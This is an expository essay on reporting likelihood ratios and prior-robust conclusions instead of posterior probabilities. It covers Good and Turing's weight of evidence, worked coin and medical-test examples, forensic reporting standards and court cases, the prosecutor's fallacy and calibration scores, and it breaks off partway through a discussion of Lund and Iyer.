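# Reporting likelihood ratios and prior-robust conclusions instead of posteriors

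## What a likelihood ratio says and what a posterior adds

People who have weighed some evidence usually report a probability, such as a 65% chance that a coin is unfair or a 1 in 200 chance that a patient is infected. This posterior probability, or posterior, is the probability they give a hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. It depends on both the evidence and their prior, the probability they gave the hypothesis before considering that evidence. Two people with different priors can reason correctly from the same evidence and reach different posteriors. Someone who hears only the posteriors cannot tell how much of each comes from the evidence.

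Instead of a posterior, an analyst can report a likelihood ratio, as many forensic scientists already do in court. This is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Another option is to report only the conclusions that hold for every prior in a stated range.

A positive result on a medical test can have a high likelihood ratio and still leave a low posterior probability of disease. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, gives an example with figures that he attributes, without a citation, to a study of Chinese blood donors. About 1 donor in 100,000 had HIV. The screening test came back positive for 99.7% of infected people and 0.2% of uninfected people, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 99.7 divided by 0.2, or about 500. A donor who tests positive still has only about a 1 in 200 chance of being infected,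 because the prior probability of infection was so low. In a group where 1 person in 10 had the virus, the likelihood ratio would be the same, but the higher prior would raise the probability of infection after a positive result to about 98%.

### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1/2 corresponds to odds of 1, a probability of 9/10 to odds of 9, and a probability of 20% to odds of 1/4, or 1:4. Let H be the hypothesis, not-H its negation and E the evidence, and let P(E | H) mean the probability of E supposing that H is true. Bayes' theorem gives a posterior for H and another for not-H:

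P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(not-H) × P(E | not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), which appears in both:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior affects only the first factor and the evidence only the second, at least when each hypothesis fixes a definite probability for the evidence. A composite hypothesis, which covers several scenarios that predict the evidence differently, complicates this. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves everyone's odds unchanged.

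The statistician I. J. Good (1985), in *Weight of Evidence*, started from two requirements. First, the strength of the evidence for H should depend only on P(E | H) and P(E | not-H), which in a trial are the probabilities of the evidence given guilt and given innocence. Second, the final probability of H should depend only on that strength and on the initial probability. He derived from these that any acceptable measure of strength must rise with the likelihood ratio and depend on nothing else.

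The requirements rule out some natural alternatives, including the number of percentage points by which the evidence moved someone's opinion. Moving from 1/2 to 3/4 takes a likelihood ratio of 3, but moving from 3/4 to 1, a change of the same size, takes evidence that could not have occurred if the hypothesis were false.

### Weight of evidence

Good called the logarithm of the ratio the "weight of evidence". Taking logarithms turns the product in the odds form into a sum, which Good wrote as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". If two pieces of evidence are independent given H, and also independent given not-H, then the probability of both together is a product under each hypothesis. The ratios therefore multiply and their logarithms add, as Good states in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*.

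The idea came from Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, where Alan Turing's team scored evidence about the settings of the German naval Enigma machine. Good was Turing's main statistical assistant there in 1941. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, explains that Turing took logarithms partly because sums were easier to compute than products. Turing named the unit the ban, after Banbury, the town where printers produced the team's scoring sheets. A deciban, a tenth of a ban, corresponds to a ratio of about 5/4. According to Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that people can perceive intuitively.

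One of Good's examples compares a fair die with a loaded one that lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die (1/3 against 1/6), so each six adds about 3 decibans in favour of loading. Any other result is 4/5 as probable (2/3 against 5/6), so each one subtracts about 1. Ten throws with four sixes therefore give 12 − 6 = 6 decibans in favour of loading, a likelihood ratio of about 4. Someone who had thought the die equally likely to be fair or loaded would now put the probability of loading at about 80%.

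Weights of evidence can still be added when the pieces of evidence are not independent, as long as each new weight is conditional on the earlier pieces. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) gives the total as the weight of the first piece plus the weight of the second given the first. Repeating an item then adds nothing, because the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 given the original. Real evidence is often partly correlated, which makes the second term hard to estimate.

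A correct ratio can also mislead. Turing showed that if the weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is normally distributed, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. An experiment that yields 16 decibans on average (a ratio of 40) therefore has about a one in six chance of yielding less than 4 (a ratio of 2.5), and sometimes the total will be negative, meaning that the evidence counts against the true hypothesis.

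### Jane, James and the coin

The clearest case for exchanging likelihood ratios comes from an example in Salamon and Rayhawk's *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*. Jane and James want to know whether a coin is fair. Both start with an 80% probability that it is, and both know that an unfair coin would land heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times in private. Jane then reports a 65% probability that the coin is unfair, and James reports 39%.

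Jane must have seen five heads. That result has probability 0.75⁵ = 0.237 with the unfair coin and 0.5⁵ = 0.031 with a fair one, so the likelihood ratio is about 7.6. James must have seen four heads and a tail. The corresponding probabilities are 0.079 and 0.031, so his ratio is about 2.5. The prior odds of unfairness were 1:4.

| | Flips | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
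| Jane | 5 heads | 7.6 | 1.9 | 65% |
| James | 4 heads, 1 tail | 2.5 | 0.63 | 39% |
| Both together | 9 heads, 1 tail | 19.2 | 4.8 | 83% |

Averaging the two reports, as most people would first think to do, understates the combined evidence for the unfair coin. The average is 52%, which is lower than Jane's own posterior even though James's flips also favour the unfair coin. In log-odds, Jane's posterior is the prior plus her weight of evidence, and James's is the same prior plus his. Their average therefore includes the prior once, as it should, but only half of each person's evidence.

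Multiplying the two posterior odds also gives the wrong answer, 1.9 × 0.63 = 1.2, or about 55%. It uses the evidence at full strength but counts the prior of 1:4 twice. Dividing by 1:4 once gives the correct odds, 4.8. More generally, Pettigrew and Weisberg prove in *Pooling, Products, and Priors* that when two people share a prior and their evidence is independent under each hypothesis, the correct way to combine their posteriors is to multiply them and divide by the prior once.

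In their own, even starker example of averaging, two friends start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each flips it 20 times; one gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. Averaging the friends' posteriors gives a curve with two humps, one favouring tails and the other heads. But together they have seen 20 heads in 40 flips, so the correct posterior has a single peak at one half.

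When people agree, their combined evidence can justify a stronger opinion than any of them held before. If two people both began at 50% and separate evidence brought each to 70%, their combined evidence supports about 84%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues call this effect synergy in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016). They see it as a weakness of averaging that an average can never exceed the highest individual report.

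Averaging is appropriate when people have largely seen the same evidence. In an example from Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), two experts start at 1/2 and each moves to 2/3 after seeing a coin land heads. The correct combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips. In the second case, multiplying two likelihood ratios of 2 would give 4/5. The 3/4 fits a forecast of the next flip of a coin with unknown bias, where the first two heads are not independent evidence about the third flip.

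### Reusing someone else's posterior

Jane and James could recover each other's evidence because each knew the other's prior. A posterior can be nearly useless to someone who doesn't know the prior behind it. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) considers a listener who hears two forecasters with separate evidence both say 50%, but doesn't know the prior they shared. If the prior was 10%, each forecaster's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 9. The two ratios multiply to 81, which turns prior odds of 1:9 into posterior odds of 9:1, or 90%. If the prior was 90%, both forecasters saw evidence against the hypothesis, and the right answer is 10%. When these two cases are equally plausible, the listener's best forecast is 50%. If the forecasters had reported their likelihood ratios, both 9 or both 1/9, the listener would have known which case applied.

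Salamon and Rayhawk describe an everyday version. A thinks Jack is amazing, and B says he is probably good but not outstanding. If B knows Jack well, A should lower her opinion of Jack. But B may say the same thing after meeting Jack once and being very impressed, holding back only because most people are not outstanding. In that case, A should raise her opinion.

Published figures can also contain an unstated prior. Suppose an examiner, knowing that test scores contain error, shrinks each score toward the average of the candidate's group, so that an 800 from one group counts the same as a 770 from another. This may be sensible for a single score, but anyone who combines two adjusted scores pulls the estimate toward the group average twice. Two 800s then count the same as two 770s, even though the 800s are better evidence of high ability.

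Another person's prior can be useful. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that if a listener multiplies in someone else's posterior without removing the prior behind it, the result is the same as if the listener had merged that prior into their own and then updated on everybody's evidence. They consider this reasonable when the prior reflects expertise. For example, a person who has handled many similar coins may start out fairly confident that a new one is fair, and that confidence can count for as much as ten observed flips, split evenly between heads and tails. A posterior therefore adds the reporter's background judgement to the evidence. An expert with a well-informed prior has good reason to report it, but as a separate number that the listener can accept or decline.

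### The reporter's part and the reader's part

The reporter supplies the likelihood ratio, and each reader multiplies it by their own prior odds. In a criminal case, these priors can vary enormously. Good observed that the initial probability that the accused is guilty is far smaller for a random person in the world than for a resident of the town where the crime took place. He also thought the ratio was easier to judge than the two probabilities that make it up, since in legal cases these are often smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation the same way we use probabilities?*, Vollmer suggests extending the practice to ordinary conversation, with a calibration game for training and memorized ratios for common kinds of evidence. He worries, though, that correlation between pieces of evidence would make the practice less useful.

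One objection is that Jane and James would do better still to tell each other what they saw. Wei Dai makes a similar objection to exchanging posteriors in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*. In theory, people who start from the same prior can reach agreement by repeatedly announcing their posteriors, but only because each deduces what the other must have observed. James can do this with Jane's 65%, since five flips allow only six possible posteriors and only one of them is 65%. In a more complicated case, he would need to know everything she might have seen, and a single mistake would ruin the deduction. Wei Dai concludes that it seems much easier to share the information directly.

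The objection partly applies to ratios as well. Good credits Turing with a theorem that the weight of evidence captures everything the evidence contributes to a comparison of two hypotheses, but the theorem does not extend to a third. Nine heads and a tail give a ratio of 19 for the unfair coin over the fair one, and seven heads in a row give a similar ratio of 17. If someone then suggests that the coin has two heads, the single tail refutes the idea, whereas the seven heads are exactly what it predicts. Readers who had only the ratios would not see this difference. Raw observations also let readers check whether the reporter judged the likelihoods sensibly.

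The reply is that sharing every observation can be impractical. Wei Dai himself grants that two honest people may go on disagreeing because they would have to exchange an impractical amount of information. Salamon and Rayhawk put Jane and James in a crowded tavern without pen and paper, where they may not have the time or memory to list every flip. The example is a little contrived with only ten flips, but an expert whose opinion rests on years of cases is normally in this position. The expert's likelihood ratio is then a summary that other people can still combine with their own evidence. When the observations fit on a page, there is little reason not to give both the observations and the likelihood ratio.

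### Conclusions that hold for many priors

The second strategy is useful when a reader has no settled prior to multiply by, or when a reporter wants to state a conclusion rather than a factor. The reporter declares a set of priors, called a class, and reports only what follows from all of them. Such a result is a prior-robust conclusion. In the coin example, where the joint ratio is 19, if reasonable people's priors for unfairness run from 10% to 50%, their posteriors run from about 68% to 95%. Everyone in the class can then conclude that the coin is more likely unfair than fair, but anyone whose prior was below about 32% cannot conclude that it is at least 90% likely to be unfair. Someone must choose where the class ends. Good, who had long argued that probabilities are often too imprecise for a single number, found the end-points of such intervals too arbitrary and preferred to spread the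 uncertainty over a bell curve of log-odds.

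## How forensic scientists report likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists have long had to report evidence to people who have their own priors. Jurors hear laboratory results alongside eyewitnesses, alibis and lawyers' arguments, and the scientist knows little about most of this other evidence. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* traces the use of likelihood ratios for legal evidence to the Dreyfus case in the late nineteenth century. It credits the British statistician Dennis Lindley with significantly advancing the field in 1977.

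### Lindley's division of labour

*A Problem in Forensic Science* (Lindley, 1977) considers a burglar who breaks a window. Police find fragments of window glass on a suspect's clothing. A laboratory measures the refractive index (how strongly the glass bends light) of these fragments and of glass from the scene. The values are close but not identical, because measurements of small fragments contain error.

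The top of the likelihood ratio is the probability of such close values if the fragments came from the broken window. The bottom is the probability of the same values if the fragments came from other glass, which depends on how common that refractive index is. A close match on an unusual index is therefore stronger evidence than an equally close match on a common one.

In *Reply to Shafer*, Lindley (1981) argued that the forensic scientist should give the probability of the findings if the defendant is guilty and their probability if the defendant is innocent. The jury should then divide the first by the second and multiply the result by the odds of guilt it had reached without the forensic evidence. Lindley argued that an expert should not testify that there are great odds in favour of a hypothesis, because the expert "has no right to speak to the prior probability".

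The statistician Glenn Shafer objected that this method compares two probabilities that are usually both tiny. Lindley replied that almost everything that happens is improbable when described in enough detail. If a lecturer writes down the names of 8 students, each with one of only 10 possible names, any particular list has a probability of 10⁻⁸. Nobody finds the list suspicious unless some other hypothesis would make it much more probable. A small probability means little by itself, so the expert needs at least two hypotheses to compare.

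Lindley's original paper treated a true match between the glass samples as proof of guilt. He later conceded that several windows may have the same refractive index, so even a perfect match shows only that the glass came from one of them. Forensic scientists now try to avoid this kind of mistake by stating exactly which hypotheses a ratio compares. Lund and Iyer (2016), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, opened a further dispute over whether jurors can simply adopt an expert's ratio. They stressed that Lindley's juror uses her own ratio.

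### Building an evaluative report

A report that weighs findings for a court is called an evaluative report. The main European guide to writing one is from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015). *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer for lawyers by Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), uses a simplified real case as its example. A burglar smashed a phone shop's window with a hammer, leaving behind the hammer and a large bloodstain on the window frame. The same night, police arrested a Mr S and took his clothes and a DNA sample.

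The scientist starts with the issue in dispute and chooses a pair of competing propositions, the forensic term for hypotheses. The dispute over the bloodstain is about its source, so the propositions are that the blood came from Mr S and that it came from an unknown, unrelated person. Choosing propositions for the hammer is harder. Mr S says that he had a nosebleed after a pub fight that night and must have met the real offender, whose glove could have carried Mr S's DNA to the handle. The useful propositions here are about an activity, either that Mr S handled the hammer or that someone else handled it and transferred his DNA. The court decides whether he is guilty of burglary.

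A likelihood ratio can be impressive but irrelevant if it answers the wrong question. In one of ENFSI's examples, a suspect accused of sexual assault has the victim's DNA on his fingers, which he explains by ordinary social contact. Nobody disputes that the DNA is hers, so a huge ratio for her being its source would not help settle the dispute, though a court might take it as powerful evidence of the assault. ENFSI tells scientists not to fall back on the source question just because they lack data about the activity.

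If a suspect refuses to comment, the scientist has no defence proposition to work with. ENFSI allows the scientist to adopt a reasonable one, provided that they warn in the report that a different alternative could change the result. The proposition "He had nothing to do with it" can make the ratio as large as possible, even though it may look neutral. If the scientist doesn't adopt a proposition, they can list possible explanations or state the findings, without claiming to have measured the strength of the findings.

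ENFSI also asks scientists to write down, before the examination, what they might find and how probable each result would be under each proposition. This makes it harder to change the question afterwards to suit the findings. In another ENFSI example, prosecutors allege that a man kicked in a double-glazed window. The examiner expects to find many fragments from both panes on his clothes if he did, but finds only two, both matching the same pane. Switching to the question of whether those two fragments came from that pane would be misleading, because it would hide how little glass there was, which is the most informative finding.

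To assess the proposition that someone else was the source, the scientist also has to choose a population of other possible sources. For DNA, this means deciding whose profiles to count. ENFSI notes that the relevant ethnic origin is the perpetrator's, not the suspect's, since the question is who else could have left the trace. If the realistic alternative is the suspect's brother, figures for unrelated people don't apply, because brothers share much more DNA. For glass, scientists use surveys of how often fragments turn up on the clothes of people who come to police attention for other reasons.

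The scientist then assigns the two probabilities. If this isn't possible, the scientist cannot evaluate the findings. The probabilities can be based on published surveys, experiments that imitate the case and, where these are lacking, professional experience. Even for a judgement from experience, ENFSI requires the scientist to give a number between 0 and 1 and explain its basis.

In the phone shop case, the reported DNA profile from the bloodstain was more than a billion times more probable if Mr S had left the stain than if an unknown, unrelated person had. The ratio for the DNA on the hammer was about 400, and the glass on his clothes gave "strong support" to the proposition that he broke the window. Multiplying the two DNA ratios would not give the strength of the case against him, because they compare different propositions.

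The wording has to address both propositions. Champod and colleagues contrast such wording with the common statement that the glass on a suspect's garment is "consistent with" the broken window. That statement covers only the prosecution's account, and the glass may be just as consistent with the defence's.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose a trace at a crime scene has a profile shared by 1 person in 1,000, and the suspect has this profile. If the suspect left the trace, the probability of a match is 1, ignoring laboratory error. If someone else left it, the probability is 1/1,000. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 1,000.

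Suppose also that nothing else connects him to the crime, and that 100,000 other people could equally well have left the trace. His prior odds are then 1:100,000. Multiplying by 1,000 gives posterior odds of 1:100, or a probability of about 1%. Counting people gives the same result, because about 100 of the other 100,000 share the profile, which makes him one of about 101 candidates. If other evidence had already brought the prior odds to 1:1, the same match would give posterior odds of 1,000:1, or a probability of about 99.9%.

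The prosecutor's fallacy is to tell the court that, because only 1 person in 1,000 has the profile, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone other than the defendant left the trace. This confuses the probability of the findings given a proposition with the probability of the proposition given the findings. The University of Twente's *Interview with Didier Meuwly* illustrates the difference with a cow, which very probably has four legs, although an animal with four legs is probably not a cow. The prosecutor's figure of 1 in 1,000 is right only for someone whose prior odds were even, so anyone who states it has supplied a prior on the jury's behalf, probably without noticing.

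The correct and incorrect statements can differ by only a few words. "The findings are 1,000 times more probable if he left the trace" correctly reports a likelihood ratio, but "It is 1,000 times more probable that he left the trace" reports posterior odds. Lindley found the same error in the Collins case, a 1960s California robbery trial. He thought the likelihood ratio was large and "fairly sound", but the prior odds were so small that the posterior odds were only modest.

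*Forensic Science Activities* (FSR-GUI-0004, 2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, gives experts standard wording to prevent the error. It suggests explaining that the ratio concerns how probable the observations are, and that it does not follow that one proposition is more likely to be true than the other.

### What the standards require

Several bodies have set out this method in written rules. ENFSI wrote its rules for its member laboratories across Europe. In the United States and Canada, the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, SWGDAM (2025), issued guidelines for DNA comparisons in April 2025. The international standard ISO 21043-4 followed in June and covers every forensic discipline (ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025)). ISO standards are voluntary, but European Accreditation (2025) refers laboratories to this one for guidance on forensic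 opinions.

These documents mix requirements, usually marked by "shall", with recommendations, marked by "should".

| Issued by | Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| ENFSI | Give the ratio, a verbal equivalent or both, and indicate the order of magnitude; record the basis of each probability | Consider how the ratio would change with different probabilities |
| SWGDAM | Report the number whichever side it favours, except for some exclusions; keep every calculated value | Print the whole verbal scale if using one; have no "inconclusive" range |
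| ISO | Use documented methods that suit their purpose; assess a ratio for each pair of propositions; limit categorical opinions | Support the methods with validation studies |
| Forensic Science Regulator | Say so when a conclusion rests only on experience, and supply the full verbal scale | Match the precision of the ratio to the data; test experts regularly |

Validation is in the right-hand column, which matters when a reader sees that a laboratory follows the ISO standard. The English rules on validation are stricter. The Regulator's guidance is mostly recommendations, but it supports a statutory code that requires laboratories to validate their methods of interpretation.

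ENFSI and the Regulator disagree about what experts should do when data are scarce. ENFSI wants a number even if it comes from experience. The Regulator prefers the precision of the answer to reflect the quality of the data. Under the Regulator's approach, an expert with a good data set reports two significant figures for a ratio of 10 or more. An expert with limited data that other experts can inspect gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". An expert relying only on experience that nobody else can inspect chooses a phrase from the verbal scale that doesn't imply a number. *Current state*, a review of how experts assess DNA transfer, describes the resulting advice on numbers and words as ambiguous.

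A number from memory may look more exact than it is, but jurors can't multiply their odds by a phrase with no number attached. The phrase used for a given ratio also varies between countries. A ratio of 5,000 is "strong support" on ENFSI's example scale and "moderate support" on SWGDAM's.

SWGDAM advises laboratories not to call likelihood ratios near 1 "inconclusive". Some had done so, partly to avoid reporting false support for a person's DNA being in a sample. But a ratio of 4 or 1/4 still carries information, and the 1/4 may help a defendant. SWGDAM also says that if the calculation gives different ratios for different population groups, such as 4, 1 and 0.1, a laboratory that reports only one should report the lowest. This protects defendants, but jurors who multiply their prior odds by the lowest ratio are using a deliberately cautious number, which may not be the expert's best estimate.

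### Categorical opinions

The ISO standard also lets experts give a categorical opinion that a proposition is true, for example that a particular gun fired a bullet. They may do so only when they judge that "it would be impossible to obtain the observations" if any alternative were true, and they must not express the opinion as a statement of fact.

In the odds formula, this condition makes the denominator of the likelihood ratio zero and the ratio infinite. Jurors who accept the condition must then become certain of the proposition whatever prior they began with, unless they had ruled it out completely. The division of labour disappears because the jury's prior no longer affects the conclusion.

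Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, argue that examiners can almost never justify such a judgement. A firearms examiner who attributes a bullet to one gun implicitly excludes every other gun that could have fired it, but has compared the bullet with only a few. To exclude even one more gun, the examiner would have to know the range of marks it can leave. The examiner instead assumes that the untested guns could not have produced the marks. The exception is a closed set, such as a case where only three guns could have fired the bullet and the laboratory has tested them all.

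One defence of the clause is that its condition, properly applied, is strict enough to stop examiners from making most identifications. Kotsoglou and Biedermann find this too hopeful because the condition depends on human judgement and is therefore open to bias, a point they cite from *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025). Their objection looks strong for identifications but weaker for exclusions, because a single clear difference can rule out a source without surveying the alternatives. ISO's example of a categorical opinion is an exclusion, and the Regulator reserves such opinions mainly for exclusions and for classifying materials such as drugs. ENFSI leaves categorical identifications outside its guideline but adds that the strength of the underlying comparison is still a likelihood ratio.

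### The English courts and R v T

English judges have resisted both halves of Lindley's scheme. In *R v Adams*, a rape case of the 1990s, the defence asked jurors to do the multiplication themselves. It illustrated the method with prior odds of 200,000 to 1 against guilt and a DNA match probability of 1 in 20 million. If Adams was innocent, the weak identification evidence was nine times as probable as if he was guilty, and an alibi from a former girlfriend was twice as probable. These figures give odds of about 5.6 to 1 in favour of guilt, or 85%, far less than the DNA figure alone might suggest. The jury convicted Adams. The Court of Appeal allowed his first appeal but objected that using Bayes' theorem intruded on the jury's role.

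In *R v T* (2010), the same court turned to the expert's half. A jury had convicted T of murder, partly on evidence that his trainers matched marks at the scene. The footwear examiner had calculated a likelihood ratio from four features:

- The sole pattern appeared on 20% of the shoes in a Forensic Science Service database, which contributed a factor of 5.
- The size contributed a factor of 10, after an allowance for uncertainty in measuring the marks.
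- The degree of wear contributed a factor of 2.
- Damage to the shoes contributed a factor of 1, so it made no difference.

The product is 100. In the report for the trial, the examiner wrote only that there was "moderate" scientific support for the shoes having made the marks, and did not show the calculation.

The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that examiners should not use a formula to calculate probabilities for footwear evidence in ordinary cases, because the data were too uncertain. It also held that experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base, though they could still offer an opinion based on experience.

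The data were weak because the database held shoes that the Forensic Science Service had happened to receive, not a sample designed to represent the shoes that people wear. If only 5% of the relevant population wore that pattern, the pattern would have contributed a factor of 20 and the whole ratio would have been 400. The court also had good reason to object to a calculation that the defence and the jury could not see.

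Forensic statisticians answered that the remedy was wrong. A reply on StatsChat (2011), a New Zealand statistics blog, restated the principles that an expert must consider at least one alternative proposition, ask how probable the evidence is given each proposition, and take account of the circumstances of the case. According to the reply, forensic statisticians favour the ratio because it lets experts comment only on the evidence, which is all the court has asked them to do.

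The reply's logic is persuasive. An examiner who offers "moderate support" from experience still needs some idea of how common the shoes are, and dropping the formula only hides that assumption. But the reply does not make the numbers reliable, which was the court's main concern. The Regulator's guidance now offers a way to meet both concerns by keeping the ratio but reporting it more coarsely when the data are limited. It gives the pattern, size and wear of a footwear mark as an example of observations that together can produce a higher ratio.

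### Testing the ratios

A well-reasoned ratio can still be wrong, so laboratories also test their methods on many pairs of samples known to come from the same source and many known to come from different sources. They then compare the resulting ratios with the known answers.

The most popular score for such a test is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Call the proposition that two samples share a source H1 and the proposition that they do not H2, and write LR for the likelihood ratio that the method reports. Then:

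Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over the cases where H1 is true + average of log₂(1 + LR) over the cases where H2 is true]

A perfect system would report infinite ratios when H1 is true and zero when H2 is true, so its Cllr would be 0. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 gives the court no information. Every term is then log₂(1 + 1) = 1, so both averages are 1 and Cllr = ½ × (1 + 1) = 1.

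The penalty grows with the size of the error. When H2 is true, a misleading ratio of 2 receives a penalty of log₂ 3, or about 1.6, and a ratio of 100 receives about 6.7. The formula measures how surprised a reader who started with even prior odds would be by the truth after updating on the reported ratio. It therefore implicitly assumes a prior, though laboratories can draw a curve that shows the score for other priors.

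A system can be good at telling same-source pairs from different-source pairs and still score badly. For example, a system might declare a match for 90% of same-source pairs and 10% of different-source pairs, and a non-match for the rest. The correct likelihood ratios are then 9 for a match and 1/9 for a non-match. The table shows what happens if the system reports other ratios for the same results.

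| Ratio reported for a match | Ratio reported for a non-match | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1.00 |

Reporting 1,000 makes the system no better than one that always reports 1, because its occasional errors incur such large penalties. The system separates the pairs just as well, but its calibration is poor because it reports ratios of 1,000 for results that are only nine times as common when H1 is true.

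Analysts can separate the two problems by adjusting the ratios to fit the known answers as well as possible, without changing their order, and recalculating the score. The new score, 0.47 in the example, is the error from imperfect discrimination. The rest of the original score, about 0.53 for the overconfident version, is calibration error.

van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, looked for typical values. They found 136 publications from 2006 to 2022 on automated or partly automated systems, of which 80 reported Cllr in some form. Use of the measure varied by field. It appeared in 93% of the publications on speaker recognition, half of those on fingermarks and none of those on DNA.

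The scores ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison. Most systems for materials such as glass and paint scored below 0.4, and signature comparison systems mostly scored around 0.6. The face comparison system that scored 1.66 did worse in its test than one that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1. These figures probably overstate the field's typical performance, because the reviewers kept only the best system for each data set. They found no clear pattern showing what counts as a good score. The studies used different data, and an easy set of recordings can make a mediocre system look excellent. The reviewers called for public benchmark data sets so that laboratories could compare systems directly.

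DNA laboratories have other checks, including one based on a rule that SWGDAM attributes to Turing. The rule is that when H2 is true, the probability of getting a ratio of at least x is no more than 1/x. This is because every finding with a ratio of at least x is at most 1/x times as probable under H2 as under H1. The total probability of all such findings under H1 cannot exceed 1, so their total under H2 cannot exceed 1/x.

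A laboratory can therefore compare a DNA sample with thousands of simulated people who did not contribute to it. If clearly more than 1 in 1,000 of them produce ratios of 1,000 or more, the method overstates the evidence. In an example from SWGDAM, the highest ratio for a mixed sample was 85 among 10,000 non-contributors and 270,000 among a million. Even the second figure is within the rule, which allows up to about four ratios that high in a million comparisons. SWGDAM opposes an "inconclusive" range based on the highest ratio from a non-contributor, partly because the range would widen as more people were tested.

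Human examiners also need testing. The Regulator recommends proficiency tests with known answers, ideally without the examiners knowing they are being tested. But it defines calibration partly as agreement between experts, and experts can agree and still overstate the evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports a likely example. For one pair of face images, most examiners chose "strong support" for the images showing the same person, but the calculated likelihood ratio was only about 27. On ENFSI's example scale, "strong support" starts at 1,000.

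## Whether an expert's ratio can replace the reader's own

Lindley wanted the expert to supply the likelihood ratio and the jury to supply the prior. That division works neatly when each hypothesis gives the evidence one definite probability, but many hypotheses in court do not. "Someone else left the blood", for example, is a composite hypothesis that covers the defendant's brother, a neighbour and a stranger, and the brother's DNA is the most likely to match the stain.

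### Priors inside the ratio

To get a single probability for the evidence from a composite hypothesis, someone has to average over its scenarios, weighting each by its probability supposing that the hypothesis is true. These probabilities are its internal weights. Lund and Iyer give the general formula in the 2017 journal version of their paper. In slightly different notation, it is:

LR = (w₁ × L₁ + w₂ × L₂ + …) / (v₁ × M₁ + v₂ × M₂ + …)

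On the top line, L₁, L₂ and so on are the probabilities of the evidence in each scenario where the defendant is guilty, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the internal weights of those scenarios, which add up to 1. On the bottom line, the M's and v's are the corresponding figures for the scenarios where the defendant is not guilty. The prior probability of guilt does not appear in the formula, but the internal weights are priors too, because they express what someone believed about the scenarios before considering the evidence.

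Suppose a bloodstain yields a partial DNA profile that matches the suspect. The probability of a match is 1 if he left the blood, 0.25 if his brother did, and 0.001 if a stranger did. The likelihood ratio for "the suspect left it" against "someone else left it" depends on how likely the brother is to have left it if the suspect didn't. The last column of the table shows the posterior probability for a reader with prior odds of 1:100.

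| Internal weight of the brother | Probability of a match if someone else left the blood | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.00349 | about 287 | 74% |
| 10% | 0.0259 | about 39 | 28% |

Every row uses the same laboratory measurements and differs only in how suspicious the brother seemed before the test. A DNA analyst has no special knowledge of that. A juror who has heard that the brother was in town that night may reasonably use a different row from the analyst.

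Internal weights also change as evidence comes in. Suppose the laboratory tests a second part of the DNA and finds another match, with the same three probabilities and results that are independent within each scenario. For a reader who began with a weight of 10% for the brother, the first match has a ratio of 39. It also makes strangers very unlikely, so if the suspect didn't leave the blood, there is now a 97% chance that his brother did. The second match therefore has a ratio of only about 4, and the total is about 160, not the 1,500 that would come from multiplying 39 by itself.

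The expert can avoid choosing weights by reporting a separate ratio for each scenario, here 1,000 against a stranger and 4 against the brother. Readers can then apply their own weights. This is practical with two or three scenarios but not with thousands.

The weights do not matter when every alternative makes a match equally probable. If the only alternatives are unrelated strangers, each with a 0.001 probability of matching, the average is 0.001 however a reader divides the weight among them. This is why many DNA ratios seem not to depend on priors. But the analyst has given a weight of zero to everyone outside the chosen population, including the brother. In their 2016 preprint, Lund and Iyer add that an explanation nobody has thought of also gets a weight of zero, usually by accident.

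### The case against borrowing a ratio

Lund and Iyer's objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the scenarios. They start from the premise, shared with Lindley, that probabilities are personal. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, illustrate this with a machine that tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. Someone sure that the tosses are fair gives the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads. Someone who starts with no idea of the coin's bias gives it 0.6. Someone who suspects that the machine drifts, so that each result depends on the one before, gives it about 0.3. All three have reasoned consistently from the same data. Likelihood ratios are made of probabilities, so two people can also disagree about a ratio without either making a mistake.

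The next premise is that Bayes' theorem is a rule about the consistency of one person's probabilities. It tells a juror that:

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × juror's likelihood ratio

Lund and Iyer say that many forensic scientists have replaced this with a hybrid:

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

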